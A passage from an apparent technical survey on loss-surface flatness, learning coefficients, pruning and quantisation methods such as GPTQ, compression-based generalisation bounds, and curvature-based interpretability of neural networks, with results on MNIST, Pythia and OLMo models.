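Huang and colleagues compared minima that generalize well with minima deliberately trained to generalize poorly. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) instead compared minima found with little data to better ones found with more. They trained networks on subsets of MNIST of different sizes, then measured the volume of each network's basin using the loss on the same 60 images, which every network fitted almost perfectly. The networks trained on only those 60 images had the largest basins and a test accuracy of about 67%, while those trained on all 60,000 images had much smaller basins and an accuracy of about 98%.

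The same happened with CIFAR-10 and with images of house numbers and clothing. In the loss landscape of a given training set, networks trained on that set had larger basins than networks trained on more data. This supports the idea that training favours large basins, but contradicts the idea that the largest basin generalises best. Adding data removes the large basins that generalise poorly, because the networks in them fail on the new examples.

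Even the basins that training finds get smaller as the dataset grows. Over three orders of magnitude in dataset size, the longest distance to the edge of the basin was roughly proportional to a power of the number of examples. For a fully connected network the power was −0.18 on MNIST and −0.34 on CIFAR-10, so a thousand times as much data would cut the distance to 28% and 10% of its original length, respectively. The exact powers mean little because they depend on how the basin is measured. Lowering the loss cutoff from 0.1 to 0.01 changed the MNIST power to −0.26, and leaving out the adjustment for weight scale changed it to −0.09.

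Smaller basins do not always mean better generalisation. Adding mislabelled examples shrank the basins more than adding the same number of correct ones, and on MNIST about 3% of mislabelled data was enough to make a visible difference. When Fan and colleagues held the training data fixed, smaller batches and SAM both gave larger basins and better test accuracy, in line with Keskar and colleagues. The sign of the relation between volume and generalisation therefore depends on whether the networks differ in their optimiser or in their data.

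The free-energy formula may explain this. With few examples, the λ log n term matters most and favours a simple solution with a large volume, even if it predicts new data badly. With more examples, that solution's errors outweigh the advantage of its volume, and the formula favours a more accurate solution with a smaller volume. Fan and colleagues did not estimate λ, so this remains an interpretation of their results.

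Two of Fan and colleagues' tasks, a two-dimensional spiral dataset and modular arithmetic, did not follow the pattern. On these, networks trained on more data sometimes had larger basins than networks trained on less. Differences between random seeds were about as large as differences between datasets. They suggest that many small basins may together occupy more volume than a few large ones, but they did not count the basins.

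Grokking also occurs in networks trained on modular arithmetic. In one such network with a single hidden layer, the basin shrank steadily between 500 and 5,000 epochs, while the training loss barely changed and test accuracy rose sharply. Han and colleagues had found the opposite in a transformer, where relative flatness improved around the time of grokking. The two studies used different networks and measures, and nobody has yet applied both measures to the same run. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains grokking as selection between basins. The steady shrinkage fits better with gradual change along a valley than with a sudden jump from a small basin to a large one.

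### Bayesian sampling and SGD

The most serious objection to applying this theory to neural networks is that it describes Bayesian sampling, while engineers train networks with SGD. A posterior distribution weights every region of parameter space by its volume and fit, whereas SGD follows one path from one starting point and may never come near most of that volume. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that the link between λ and what a model tends to learn is rigorous only for Bayesian learning, though they suspect it also holds for SGD.

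The objection applies to the claims that training prefers minima with a low λ and that those minima generalise better. It doesn't affect the volume law, which is a theorem about the loss function and so holds at a minimum however the network got there. It also doesn't affect the estimator, which uses Bayesian sampling only to measure λ.

One defence treats SGD as an approximate sampler. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that SGD with a constant learning rate, once near an optimum, moves around it with a stable distribution, and that suitable settings make this distribution approximate the posterior. The result describes movement around one optimum and is little help in explaining which of several distant optima SGD reaches. Smith and Le had noted that SGD would sample from the posterior if its noise were constant and equally strong in every direction,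 but batch noise usually isn't.

Mingard and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested the claim by comparing functions instead of weights. They trained many networks with SGD to zero training error and counted how often each set of test predictions appeared. They then estimated the probability of the same predictions under the Bayesian posterior, using Gaussian processes, which approximate very wide networks. The two probabilities were closely correlated, and the few functions that held most of the posterior probability were also the ones SGD found most often. They concluded that, to a first approximation, SGD behaves like a Bayesian sampler and is not the main source of the preference for simple functions. They also found smaller differences that depended on the optimiser.

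SGD's results can correlate closely with the Bayesian posterior and still differ from it in important ways. Guessing weights at random until they fit the data, as in the gradient-free experiments, is a direct form of Bayesian sampling. In Peleg and Hein's comparison, it did clearly worse than SGD with normal starting weights. This shows that SGD can improve substantially on the posterior, though the gap may be smaller with more training data than they used.

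Lau and colleagues also tested entropy-SGD, an optimiser designed to minimise a local version of the free energy. On MNIST it reached minima with lower estimates of λ than ordinary SGD did, so any preference SGD has for degenerate minima is weaker than it could be. The stages in transformer training are also only partly consistent with the Bayesian account, in which the typical jump lowers the loss and raises λ. Hoogland and colleagues found stages in which the estimated λ fell, and they say that no current theory of how networks develop explains these stages.

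Joar Skalse has raised a separate objection, that a low λ need not mean a simple function. A region's volume depends on how the model turns weights into functions, so to say that a model prefers functions with a large volume only restates what the model is. Lau and colleagues accept the point and give an example with one weight w between 0 and 1:

f(x) = w⁸ × (simple function) + (1 − w⁸) × (random lookup table).

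If the simple function is the right answer, the loss near w = 1 rises as the square of the distance and λ is ½. If the lookup table is right, the loss near w = 0 rises as w¹⁶ and λ is 1/16, so the lookup table has the larger low-loss volume in this model. Real architectures may well give simple functions more volume, as the experiments with random weights suggest, but that would be a property of the architectures and doesn't follow from the volume law.

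## Compression as a test of effective dimension

If a trained network depends on only a few directions in parameter space, engineers should be able to store it in far fewer bits than its weights normally need. They compress networks mainly by quantisation, which rounds each weight to one of a few allowed values, and by pruning, which sets some weights to zero. Both move the network to another point in parameter space, so how much the loss increases depends on its shape around the trained weights.

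Suppose the allowed values are a distance Δ apart. Rounding then moves each weight by at most Δ/2, and the squared error averages Δ²/12. If the errors in different weights are independent, the second-order approximation at a minimum gives

average rise in loss = (Δ²/24) × Hessian trace.

Directions of zero curvature add nothing to the trace, so rounding along them does not raise the loss at second order. In the two-weight network with Δ = 0.1, the formula gives a rise in loss of about 0.0008 at (1, 1) and 0.042 at (10, 0.1). Using one bit fewer per weight doubles Δ, which quadruples the rise.

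Successfully compressing a network puts an upper limit on the information it needed, but a failed attempt doesn't establish a lower limit, because another scheme might have worked. For example, the minimum at (10, 0.1) is sensitive to rounding, but rescaling the weights to (1, 1) first would remove the problem. The upper limit also applies only to the data used to measure the loss, since a compressed model may do well on ordinary text but have lost an ability that such text rarely requires.

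### Second-order pruning

The simplest way to prune a network is to delete its smallest weights. In 1989, Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, proposed deleting the weights whose removal would raise the training loss least. Deleting weight w_k is a displacement of −w_k along one axis. At a minimum, if one ignores the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian, the predicted rise in loss is

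½ h_kk w_k²,

where h_kk is the k-th diagonal entry. Le Cun and colleagues called this the weight's saliency. By this rule a small weight can be important if the loss curves sharply along it, and a large one can be dispensable if the loss is flat. Computing all the diagonal entries takes about as much work as computing a gradient.

They tested the rule on a digit recogniser with 2,578 parameters. The sum of the saliencies predicted the rise in loss well for about the first 800 deletions, after which the neglected terms began to matter. With retraining, they could delete about 1,500 parameters, or 60%, with almost no change in performance on the training or test set.

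Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, objected that the off-diagonal entries were large in every network they examined. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, lets the remaining weights compensate for the deleted one. It looks for the displacement δ that minimises ½δᵀHδ subject to the condition that weight q becomes zero. A Lagrange multiplier gives

δ = −(w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq) × (column q of H⁻¹)

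rise in loss = w_q² / (2[H⁻¹]_qq).

For example, take two weights whose Hessian has 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 off it, as happens when their inputs are strongly correlated. Deleting a weight of 0.5 raises the loss by 0.125 if the other weight is left unchanged. Optimal Brain Surgeon raises the other weight by 0.45, so the loss rises by only 0.024. This adjustment avoids most of the increase because the loss is nearly flat in the direction that lowers one weight and raises the other.

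On three small benchmark problems, Hassibi and Stork cut networks from 58 weights to 14, from 39 to 15, and from 39 to 4 without losing accuracy. On a fourth problem, learning exclusive or, two simpler pruning methods sometimes deleted a weight the network needed, and retraining didn't help.

The second-order rule fails in the two-weight network. At (1, 1) the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue, so Optimal Brain Surgeon, taken to its limit, predicts that deleting the first weight will not increase the loss if the second rises to 2. But the output is then 0 × 2 = 0 and the loss is ½, because the curve of minima bends away from the straight flat direction long before the first weight reaches zero. Optimal Brain Damage, the cruder rule, happens to predict the correct loss here.

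In 2019, Frankle and Carbin published a pruning result they called the lottery-ticket hypothesis. They trained a network, deleted its smallest weights, reset the surviving ones to their original starting values and trained again. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, subnetworks with a fifth of the weights or fewer often matched the full network, though they did worse from new random starting values. This suggests a lot of redundancy, but they had to train the full network to find the subnetwork. The number of surviving weights also understates the length of the subnetwork's description, which has to record where those weights are. If a network keeps 10% of its weights in no particular pattern, their positions alone take about 4.7 bits per surviving weight.

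### Rounding language models layer by layer

Nobody can store or invert the full Hessian of a language model with billions of weights. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, avoided the problem by treating each layer separately. If W is a layer's weight matrix and the columns of X are its inputs on a small set of sample texts, they look for rounded weights Ŵ that minimise

‖WX − ŴX‖².

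Each row of W contributes separately to this error, and the Hessian for every row is the same matrix, 2XXᵀ. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, this matrix has only 16.8 million entries. The error is exactly quadratic in the weights, so the bending that made the second-order rule fail in the two-weight network can't occur within a layer.

GPTQ then applies the Optimal Brain Surgeon update to rounding:

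1. Round one column of W, which holds one weight from each row.
2. Divide each rounding error by the matching diagonal entry of the inverse Hessian, and use the result to adjust the columns that are still unrounded.
3. Move on to the next column, and continue until none are left.

In the example with two correlated inputs, rounding the first weight from 0.5 to 0.4 would raise the loss by 0.005. Adding 0.09 to the second weight reduces that increase to about 0.001, but the second weight then needs rounding too, and there is no other weight left to adjust to compensate.

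An earlier version of the method used a separate order for each row and took about an hour on a network with 25 million parameters. Frantar and colleagues found that a fixed order worked nearly as well. This let all rows share one inverse Hessian, and a model with 175 billion parameters took about four hours on a single processor. Such a model takes up 326 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but fits on one 80-gigabyte processor at 3 bits. Frantar and colleagues reported little loss of accuracy at 3 or 4 bits.

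SparseGPT (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) uses the same layer-wise Hessian to choose which weights to delete, and could remove half or more of the weights of models this large without retraining. Newer methods keep the framework but change what the adjustment corrects for. GPTAQ (2025), one of several successors that *Optimal Post-Training Quantization Scales and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites, accounts for the fact that a layer's inputs come from layers it has already rounded. *G$^2$PTQ* (2026) uses gradients to generalise the compensation step.

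When engineers round a model's weights only after training, 4 bits per weight is now routine and 3 bits is harder. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, applied GPTQ at both precisions to open models with up to 32 billion parameters. This reduces storage four to five times compared with 16-bit weights, or slightly less counting the scaling factor that typically accompanies each group of 128 weights. Urdshals and colleagues cite evidence that pruning about half the weights in a regular pattern, which Nvidia's processors support, roughly doubles the speed.

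These savings are modest next to the figures for effective dimension. A 7-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per weight still takes 28 billion bits. The layer-wise Hessian also measures only a limited kind of flatness. It is flat in directions where the sample texts produce little activity in a layer's inputs, regardless of how much the layer's output affects the final prediction.

### A code whose length depends on degeneracy

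Urdshals and colleagues asked how short a description could be in principle. They considered a two-part code in which a sender first describes a probability distribution and then uses it to encode n data points. Sender and receiver already share the architecture, so in the first part the sender only needs to specify which of the model's distributions to use. The code's redundancy is how much longer it is than the best code for someone who knew the true distribution.

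The sender can't specify a distribution with infinite precision, so the sender and receiver agree on a finite list of distributions such that every distribution the model can produce lies within a small divergence ε of one on the list. Each entry's code length is the negative logarithm of the fraction of parameter space whose settings produce distributions within ε of that entry. An entry therefore gets a shorter code when more settings produce distributions close to it.

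A smaller ε makes the first part longer and the second shorter. The best compromise shrinks ε in proportion to 1/n, because n examples can't justify finer distinctions. By the volume law, the share of parameter space then shrinks roughly as n^(−λ), where λ is the learning coefficient, and the redundancy is

λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term,

where m is the multiplicity. For a regular model with d parameters, this reduces to the classical (d/2) log n.

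With a million examples, the leading term for the deep linear network with 2,000 weights and a learning coefficient of 50 is about 1,000 bits, whereas the classical formula would give about 20,000.

The theorem shows that such a code exists but does not show that anyone can compute it for a large network. It assumes that the model can represent the true distribution exactly and that the data points are independent. Successive words in a text are not independent, so Urdshals and colleagues suggest treating each full context window as one data point. They note that this approach gives little information about abilities that involve long sequences or come from later fine-tuning.

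To connect the theorem with rounding, they give a less formal argument. Rounding d weights to a grid with spacing h divides parameter space into cells of volume h^d. For the loss to rise by less than ε, the cell around the trained weights should fit inside the low-loss region, whose volume is roughly ε^λ. Setting the two volumes equal and taking logarithms gives

bits per weight ≈ (λ/d) × log₂(1/ε).

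At a fixed tolerance, the bits needed per weight should therefore grow in proportion to the learning coefficient divided by the number of parameters.

But a cell with the same volume as the low-loss region may not fit inside it. The low-loss region around a curve of minima is long and thin, so a square cell of the same area sticks out of it. The argument also drops the volume law's constant factor, which depends on the curvatures. When d is in the billions, the logarithm of that constant can be of the same order as d, so it may affect the bits per weight far more than λ does.

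### Tests on Pythia models

Urdshals and colleagues tested the relation on Pythia, a family of language models trained on the same data in the same order. They used models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters and rounded the parameters to evenly spaced values, choosing the range that gave the lowest loss. For each checkpoint, they found the critical n_q, the smallest number of quantisation intervals that kept the rise in loss within 0.5.

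The critical n_q rose with the estimated learning coefficient, and the relationship was close to linear over a wide range of checkpoints, with an R² of about 0.98 or higher for each model. The checkpoints ran from step 2,000 to step 90,000. Urdshals and colleagues excluded later ones because the original training appeared unstable, and they left out step 90,000 for the 14-million- and 70-million-parameter models because their rounding method failed there. They also omitted some other points from the linear fits, which they marked in the plots, but they gave no rule for choosing them. These exclusions mean that the R² values overstate how well a line describes the whole of training.

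The tolerance of 0.5 is large, since it raises perplexity by about 65%. It was chosen because the loss began to climb steeply at about that level. Other tolerances gave curves of similar shape.

They also tried other ways of damaging the models:

| Change to the model | Relation to the estimated learning coefficient |
|---|---|
| Rounding, with the range set by the largest weight | Models with higher estimates tolerated less, but the linear fit was worse |
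| Replacing matrices with low-rank approximations | Mostly the same trend, but level late in training for the 6.9-billion model |
| Random noise in proportion to each weight | Largely the same trend |
| Random noise of equal size in every weight | More complicated |
| Removing attention heads, then retraining | Results too irregular to compare |

The general trend is fairly robust, but the straight line doesn't confirm the formula. The formula makes the number of bits, log₂ n_q, proportional to λ, so n_q should grow exponentially with λ. In the experiments it grew linearly. Over a narrow range, exponential and linear growth are hard to tell apart.

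The formula is also far off in absolute terms. The estimates of λ were in the hundreds for models of every size. With λ = 500, 6.9 billion parameters and a tolerance of 0.5, the formula gives less than a ten-millionth of a bit per weight, whereas restricting each weight to just three values still takes 1.6 bits per weight. Urdshals and colleagues call such estimates unrealistic for large networks and rely only on comparisons between checkpoints of one model. For a quadratic loss, their sampler's settings also put the cutoff at a curvature of 10, so the estimate may partly measure steepness, which affects rounding directly.

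Training time could also explain the correlation between the estimate and n_q. In all but the smallest models, the estimate rose smoothly throughout training, and plots of n_q against the training step looked much like plots of n_q against the estimate. Anything else that changed steadily during training would also have correlated with n_q.

### Longer training and harder rounding

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, had already found that language models become harder to round as they train on more data. They trained models with 30 to 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens and rounded them with GPTQ. The extra loss from rounding fitted the formula

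C × D^0.51 / N^0.34 × e^(−P/0.59),

where D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters, P the bits per weight and C a constant. Ten times as much data makes the extra loss 3.2 times as large, and one bit fewer makes it 5.4 times as large, not far from the factor of four that the second-order approximation gives. So ten times the data costs roughly 0.7 bits of precision. For small models at low precision, the damage eventually outgrew the benefit of more training, and the rounded model got worse. Kumar and colleagues caution that the fitted numbers depend on the training set-up.

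They suggest that a model packs more information into its weights as it sees more data, which makes each weight more sensitive. This agrees with the shrinking basins that Fan and colleagues measured, and with the free-energy formula, in which more data favours solutions with a higher learning coefficient. If the suggestion is right, effective dimension grows with data.

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on the learning rate. In SmolLM3, the damage from 4-bit rounding rose quickly at the start of training, stayed roughly level for about 10 trillion tokens while the learning rate was constant, and jumped when the developers lowered the rate. Kumar and colleagues lowered the learning rate during every run, including when they checked a second schedule on their smallest model, so they compared models that differed in data but had all gone through a decay.

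To separate the two factors, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues repeated the comparison with 70-million- and 160-million-parameter models. With the original learning rate schedule, the damage from rounding again grew with the amount of data. With a constant learning rate followed by a short decay, the damage grew more slowly in the smaller model and did not grow in the larger one. Higher peak learning rates also reduced the damage, even where the loss before rounding was about the same.

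Curvature seems to link the learning rate to the damage from rounding. In the 160-million-parameter model, the Hessian trace stayed level while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply as the rate decayed, much as the rounding damage did. In models trained at higher learning rates, rounding moved the weights further but raised the loss less. Averaging the weights of successive checkpoints instead of lowering the learning rate gave a worse model at full precision but a better one at 3 bits.

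This weakens the case that weights becoming harder to round is evidence of a growing effective dimension. SmolLM3 trained on trillions of tokens of new text without becoming much more fragile, then became fragile during a short learning rate decay that added little new data. The same doubt applies to the Pythia results, because Pythia's learning rate fell throughout training. The number of tokens may still have some effect, since rounding damage rose slowly in the smaller experiments even at a constant learning rate. Estimating the learning coefficient along a run with a long constant phase would help to show whether it depends on the amount of data or the learning rate.

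Models can also learn to tolerate rounding. Kumar and colleagues found that models trained with low-precision weights lost less performance when rounded further. They describe low precision as reducing the "effective parameter count", which is the size of a full-precision model that would reach the same loss. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) uses a similar formula for models trained with very few bits per weight. The effective parameter count doesn't measure how many directions matter in a particular trained network.

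### Generalisation bounds from compressed models

A short description also gives a guarantee about new data. If a code fixed before training can describe the network in B bits, then with probability 1 − δ over n training examples,

test error ≤ training error + √[(B ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)].

This bound is a simple relative of the PAC-Bayes inequality. With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, a network described in 10,000 bits has a test error at most 26 percentage points above its training error. The Inception network that memorised random labels has 1.65 million weights. Even at 4 bits each, the last term would be about 7, which makes the bound useless because an error rate can't exceed 1.

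Rounding alone is therefore far from enough, and researchers have combined it with training in small random subspaces. On MNIST, 750 numbers suffice for 90% of normal accuracy. If 4 bits each were enough, they would take 3,000 bits, and with 60,000 images the last term would be 13 percentage points. In 2022, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues used this combination to get informative bounds for image classifiers. In 2023, they extended it to language models by training LoRA matrices within a random subspace. Larger models compressed further and gave better bounds, so the information in a trained model need not grow with its number of weights.

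The guarantee covers the compressed network, which usually predicts less well than one trained without restrictions. Later bounds from Lotfi and colleagues count each token as a data point, which makes n far larger and allows much longer descriptions of the network. These bounds apply to models as large as Llama 2 70B and don't require an especially low effective dimension.

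## Interpreting networks through the curvature of their weights

Engineers who compress a network look for weight changes that barely hurt its performance. Knowing which changes these are also helps researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out what a trained network computes from its weights and activations. If the loss barely changes along a direction in weight space, the network's computation may not depend on that direction, and researchers may not need to explain it.

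### Rank and discarded information

When a network with one output fits k training examples perfectly and the loss is half the mean squared error, the Hessian is the average of gᵢgᵢᵀ, where gᵢ is the gradient of the network's output on example i with respect to the parameters. A small step perpendicular to every gᵢ leaves the training outputs unchanged to first order, so the curvature in that direction is zero. The rank of the Hessian, which is the number of directions with nonzero curvature, therefore equals the number of linearly independent gᵢ and can't exceed k. For example, a network with a million parameters and 50,000 training examples has at least 950,000 flat directions at such a minimum.

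There are more flat directions than p − k only if some of the gradients are linear combinations of others, which can happen when the network discards information. Suppose a hidden layer has identical activations for several inputs, perhaps because ReLU units have removed whatever distinguished them. The gradients for those inputs can then differ only in their components for weights before that layer. If there are q such weights, these gradients span at most q + 1 dimensions, however many inputs have merged. This does not establish that flat basins imply discarded information, or that flat minima generalise because the network discards irrelevant differences between inputs.

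The calculation is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. If we train the two-weight network, with output w₁w₂x, to copy the inputs 1 and 2, the output gradients are (w₂, w₁) and 2(w₂, w₁). These are parallel, so the Hessian has rank 1, and it would still have rank 1 with a thousand examples. But the network discards no information about the input, because we can recover it from the output. The rank is low because the weights affect the output only through their product w₁w₂, which one example is enough to determine.

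Low rank is only one kind of flatness. In the two-weight network, minima of equal rank differed greatly in sharpness, and a Hessian of rank 0 didn't mean the weights could move in every direction without changing the loss.

Redundant parameters make a network harder to interpret because a researcher sees only one of many sets of weights that compute the same thing. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues proposed in 2024 that interpreters should remove this degeneracy first. For example, if two hidden units have the same activation on every input in the data, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters. Weights of 5 and −4 then have the same effect as 0.5 and 0.5, so an interpreter needs to explain only the sum. But the separate values do matter if the units' activations differ on a new input.

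### Steep and flat parts of a weight matrix

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, used curvature to look for the weights that language models use to recite memorised text. Because the full Hessian was out of reach, they used K-FAC, which treats each weight matrix W separately. For one token, let a be the activations entering W and g the gradient of the loss with respect to its outputs. K-FAC needs only two averages over many tokens:

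A = average of aaᵀ

G = average of ggᵀ.

If v is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μ, and u is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ, the matrix uvᵀ is a direction in which W could change, and its approximate curvature is λμ. The curvature is high if activations are often large along v and the loss is sensitive to the layer's output along u. GPTQ's layer-wise Hessian includes only the activation factor, μ. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the exact curvature matrix would have about 280 trillion entries, while A and G together have 34 million. The method also needs no labelled data, because it computes gradients using labels sampled from the model's own predictions.

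Earlier studies had found that the loss on a memorised example is unusually sharp, since a small change to the weights can ruin an exact recitation. Merullo and colleagues argue that memorisation instead looks flat when the loss is averaged over a dataset. Suppose a shared skill uses a direction with curvature 1 on every example, and each memorised item has a private direction with curvature 100 on that item and 0 on all the others. Averaged over a million examples, the shared direction still has curvature 1, but each private direction has only 0.0001. They write that the private directions "largely cancel", but in this example the curvature is diluted, since the values being averaged are never negative.

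Activations in OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, fitted this prediction, although the differences were modest. In layer 22, the flattest half of the input directions responded 23% more strongly to memorised text than to ordinary text, while the steepest tenth responded 26% more strongly to ordinary text.

### Removing the flat part

They then removed the flat directions to see what the model would lose:

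1. Express W as a sum of the directions uvᵀ, each with its own coefficient.
2. Keep the steepest directions until they account for 60% of the total curvature.
3. Set the remaining coefficients to zero and convert the result back into an ordinary weight matrix.

They did this to two of the three matrices in the MLP blocks of layers 23, 24 and 25, without retraining. To test recitation, they gave the model 64 tokens from its pretraining data and checked whether it produced the next 48 exactly. They also tested whether it could produce the last eight tokens of famous quotations. They compared the edit with BalancedSubnet, which uses a list of memorised passages to learn which individual weights to switch off, and with dropping the smallest singular values of some weight matrices.

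| OLMo-2 7B | Pretraining text recited exactly | Quotations recited exactly | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| Smallest singular values dropped | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |

The edit generalised to the quotations far better than BalancedSubnet did, which suggests that it removes something common to many memorised passages. The researchers chose the directions without using a list of passages, although they used memorised text to choose the layers. The edit also raised perplexity by 20%, so it made ordinary prediction worse.

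In the 7-billion-parameter model, dropping singular values worked about as well as the curvature edit without using any information about curvature. The recitation results for that model therefore don't show that curvature is the right way to sort the weights. The evidence for curvature is somewhat stronger in the 1-billion-parameter model, which still recited 27.7% of the quotations after the curvature edit and 39.6% after singular values were dropped, at similar perplexity.

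What else the edited model lost is more informative about how networks use flat directions:

| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The edited model's score on GSM8K fell from 67.5% to 44.7%. In one problem it repeated the original model's reasoning word for word, but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. On MMLU-Pro, a harder set of multiple-choice questions, its score fell by a third in mathematics but did not change in computer science. Among factual questions, accuracy fell most on the rarest kinds. It fell by 78% for naming a company's chief executive, but barely changed for naming a country's largest city.

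The range for logical reasoning comes from a selection of tasks. In the full results for BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 reasoning tasks, the score for evaluating Boolean expressions rose from 76.4% to 81.2%, but the score for judging whether directions lead back to the start fell from 70.8% to 62.4%. The average fell from 49.9% to 47.5%. Reasoning held up much better than arithmetic, but not in every task.

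Merullo and colleagues don't know why arithmetic depends on flat directions. The model may have memorised sums, or it may calculate them with precise mechanisms that few inputs use. In either case, the curvature would be low when averaged across inputs. They also don't claim to have erased the memorised text, which might return after further training. When they started the prompt at a different point in the passage, the average length of exact recitation rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens.

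Part of the damage may occur because the K-FAC edit sorts directions by curvature alone, whereas Optimal Brain Damage also takes account of a weight's size. The K-FAC edit can therefore delete a large coefficient in a fairly flat direction and keep a tiny one in a steep direction. Setting thousands of coefficients to zero is also a much bigger change than the second-order approximation is meant for.

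The method worked best on an image classifier. The researchers trained a vision transformer with 86 million parameters on ImageNet after giving 10% of the training images random labels, which it could learn only by memorising them. Editing the first and last MLP blocks cut the share of these images to which the network gave the memorised label from 81.6% to 3.5%. The share it labelled correctly rose from 10.5% to 66.5%, even though it had never seen the correct labels for those images, and accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. Dropping singular values, which ignores curvature, removed as much memorisation but restored fewer correct labels (58.9%) and barely improved accuracy on new images (67.8%).

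### Flatness on the sampled data

K-FAC averages over data the researcher chooses, and Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, show how much that choice matters. They trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. The network was small enough that they could calculate each layer's curvature matrix exactly instead of using K-FAC. In one experiment they added 500 images of random noise with random labels. Keeping only the 45 steepest directions in the first layer gave nearly full accuracy on real photographs, but less than 30% on the noise images. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as they kept more directions, so no cut-off could separate them.

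In a second experiment they mislabelled 10% of the photographs. When they measured curvature only on correctly labelled examples, the steepest directions across the whole network favoured the true classes over the memorised errors. When they measured it on the full training set, this was no longer true of the whole network, though it was still true of some individual layers. The dilution argument explains the noise images well, since real photographs contributed most to the steepest directions and noise images most to the flattest. It explains the mislabelled photographs less well, since they contributed in the same proportion to steep and flat directions.

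They also give a linear model in which deleting flat directions can help or hurt. Each example has some informative features and a long "barcode" of random ones, which the model can use to fit wrong labels. Deleting the barcode lowers the error on new data. But with limited data, an informative feature that varies little gets mixed into the barcode directions, so deleting them removes it too. If few labels are wrong, it is better to keep all the directions.

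The most serious limit of these methods is that a direction that is flat on the sampled data can still affect how the network handles rare or unfamiliar inputs. Merullo and colleagues measured curvature on about 20 million tokens. If a phrase that triggers a behaviour occurs once in a billion tokens, there is a 98% chance that a sample of that size does not contain it. The weights behind that behaviour could look perfectly flat, and an interpreter who ignored flat directions would never find them. The training Jacobian gave a small-scale example, in which some directions did not change predictions for ordinary digits but did change them for images of noise. Measuring curvature on better-chosen data would help only if one already knew which inputs to include.

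The problem seems milder for common abilities. In *CrispEdit*, Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026) use K-FAC in the opposite way, to write new facts into a model's flat directions. They measure curvature on Wikipedia text, then fine-tune on the new facts, removing each gradient's components along steep directions. Song and colleagues had found that small networks do most of their learning outside the steepest directions, which suggests that a model can learn this way. The table shows the results of using *CrispEdit* to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct 3,000 facts.

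| Score | Original model | Ordinary fine-tuning | CrispEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| New facts, with a question-and-answer prompt | 2.1% | 46.8% | 80.5% |
| New facts, without that prompt | 2.9% | 9.9% | 57.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 73.5% | 50.0% | 76.0% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.3% | 45.0% | 67.9% |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 58.0% | 43.0% | 55.0% |

Wikipedia contains few school mathematics problems, yet the mathematics score was preserved. Even 100 reference samples protected most of the measured abilities. But such benchmarks can't reveal damage to abilities they don't test.

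Merullo and colleagues' edit erased what the weights already contained in flat directions, whereas CrispEdit adds a limited change on top. This may explain why the first edit badly damaged arithmetic and CrispEdit did not harm it, though the comparison is loose because the two methods edited different matrices in different models. *CurvDelta* (2026) uses K-FAC to confine the whole change to a fixed flat subspace, both for adding knowledge and for removing it. Its bound on the damage depends on both the remaining curvature and the size of the change, which fits the idea that a flat direction is safe only for changes of limited size.

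### Components used on few inputs

Averaging over a dataset hides which inputs use which weights. Similarly, the learning coefficient helped researchers see when a transformer changed during training, but not which weights were responsible. With parameter decomposition, researchers instead look for flatness one input at a time. They split a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights, chosen so that each input needs only a few. For any given input, shrinking the unneeded components, partly or completely, should not change the output. Each unneeded component is then a flat direction for that input over a long distance, not only at second order.

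*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first of these methods, attribution-based parameter decomposition. It used gradients to estimate how much each component mattered for an input, then trained the top few to reproduce the network's output on their own. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, describe three faults in the method: every component was as large as the whole network, the user had to guess in advance how many components an input would need, and gradients are often a poor estimate of the effect of removing a component.

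Their replacement, SPD, splits each weight matrix into matrices of rank 1, each the product of one column and one row. There can be more of these pieces than the matrix has rows or columns. This matters because networks can store more features than they have dimensions (called superposition), and a singular value decomposition can't separate such features. For each input, a small auxiliary network gives every piece an importance between 0 and 1. SPD then multiplies each piece by a random number between its importance and 1, and trains the pieces and the auxiliary network together so that the output stays the same. A penalty keeps the importances low. It must therefore be possible to shrink a piece with importance 0 by any amount without changing the output, while a piece with importance 1 stays as it is.

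Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD on toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew, including some with superposition and some that spread one computation over several layers. SPD recovered the known mechanisms in all of them, including two networks that had been too hard for the attribution-based method. Recovering known mechanisms is a good test of SPD, but it can't show that a language model has mechanisms of this kind.

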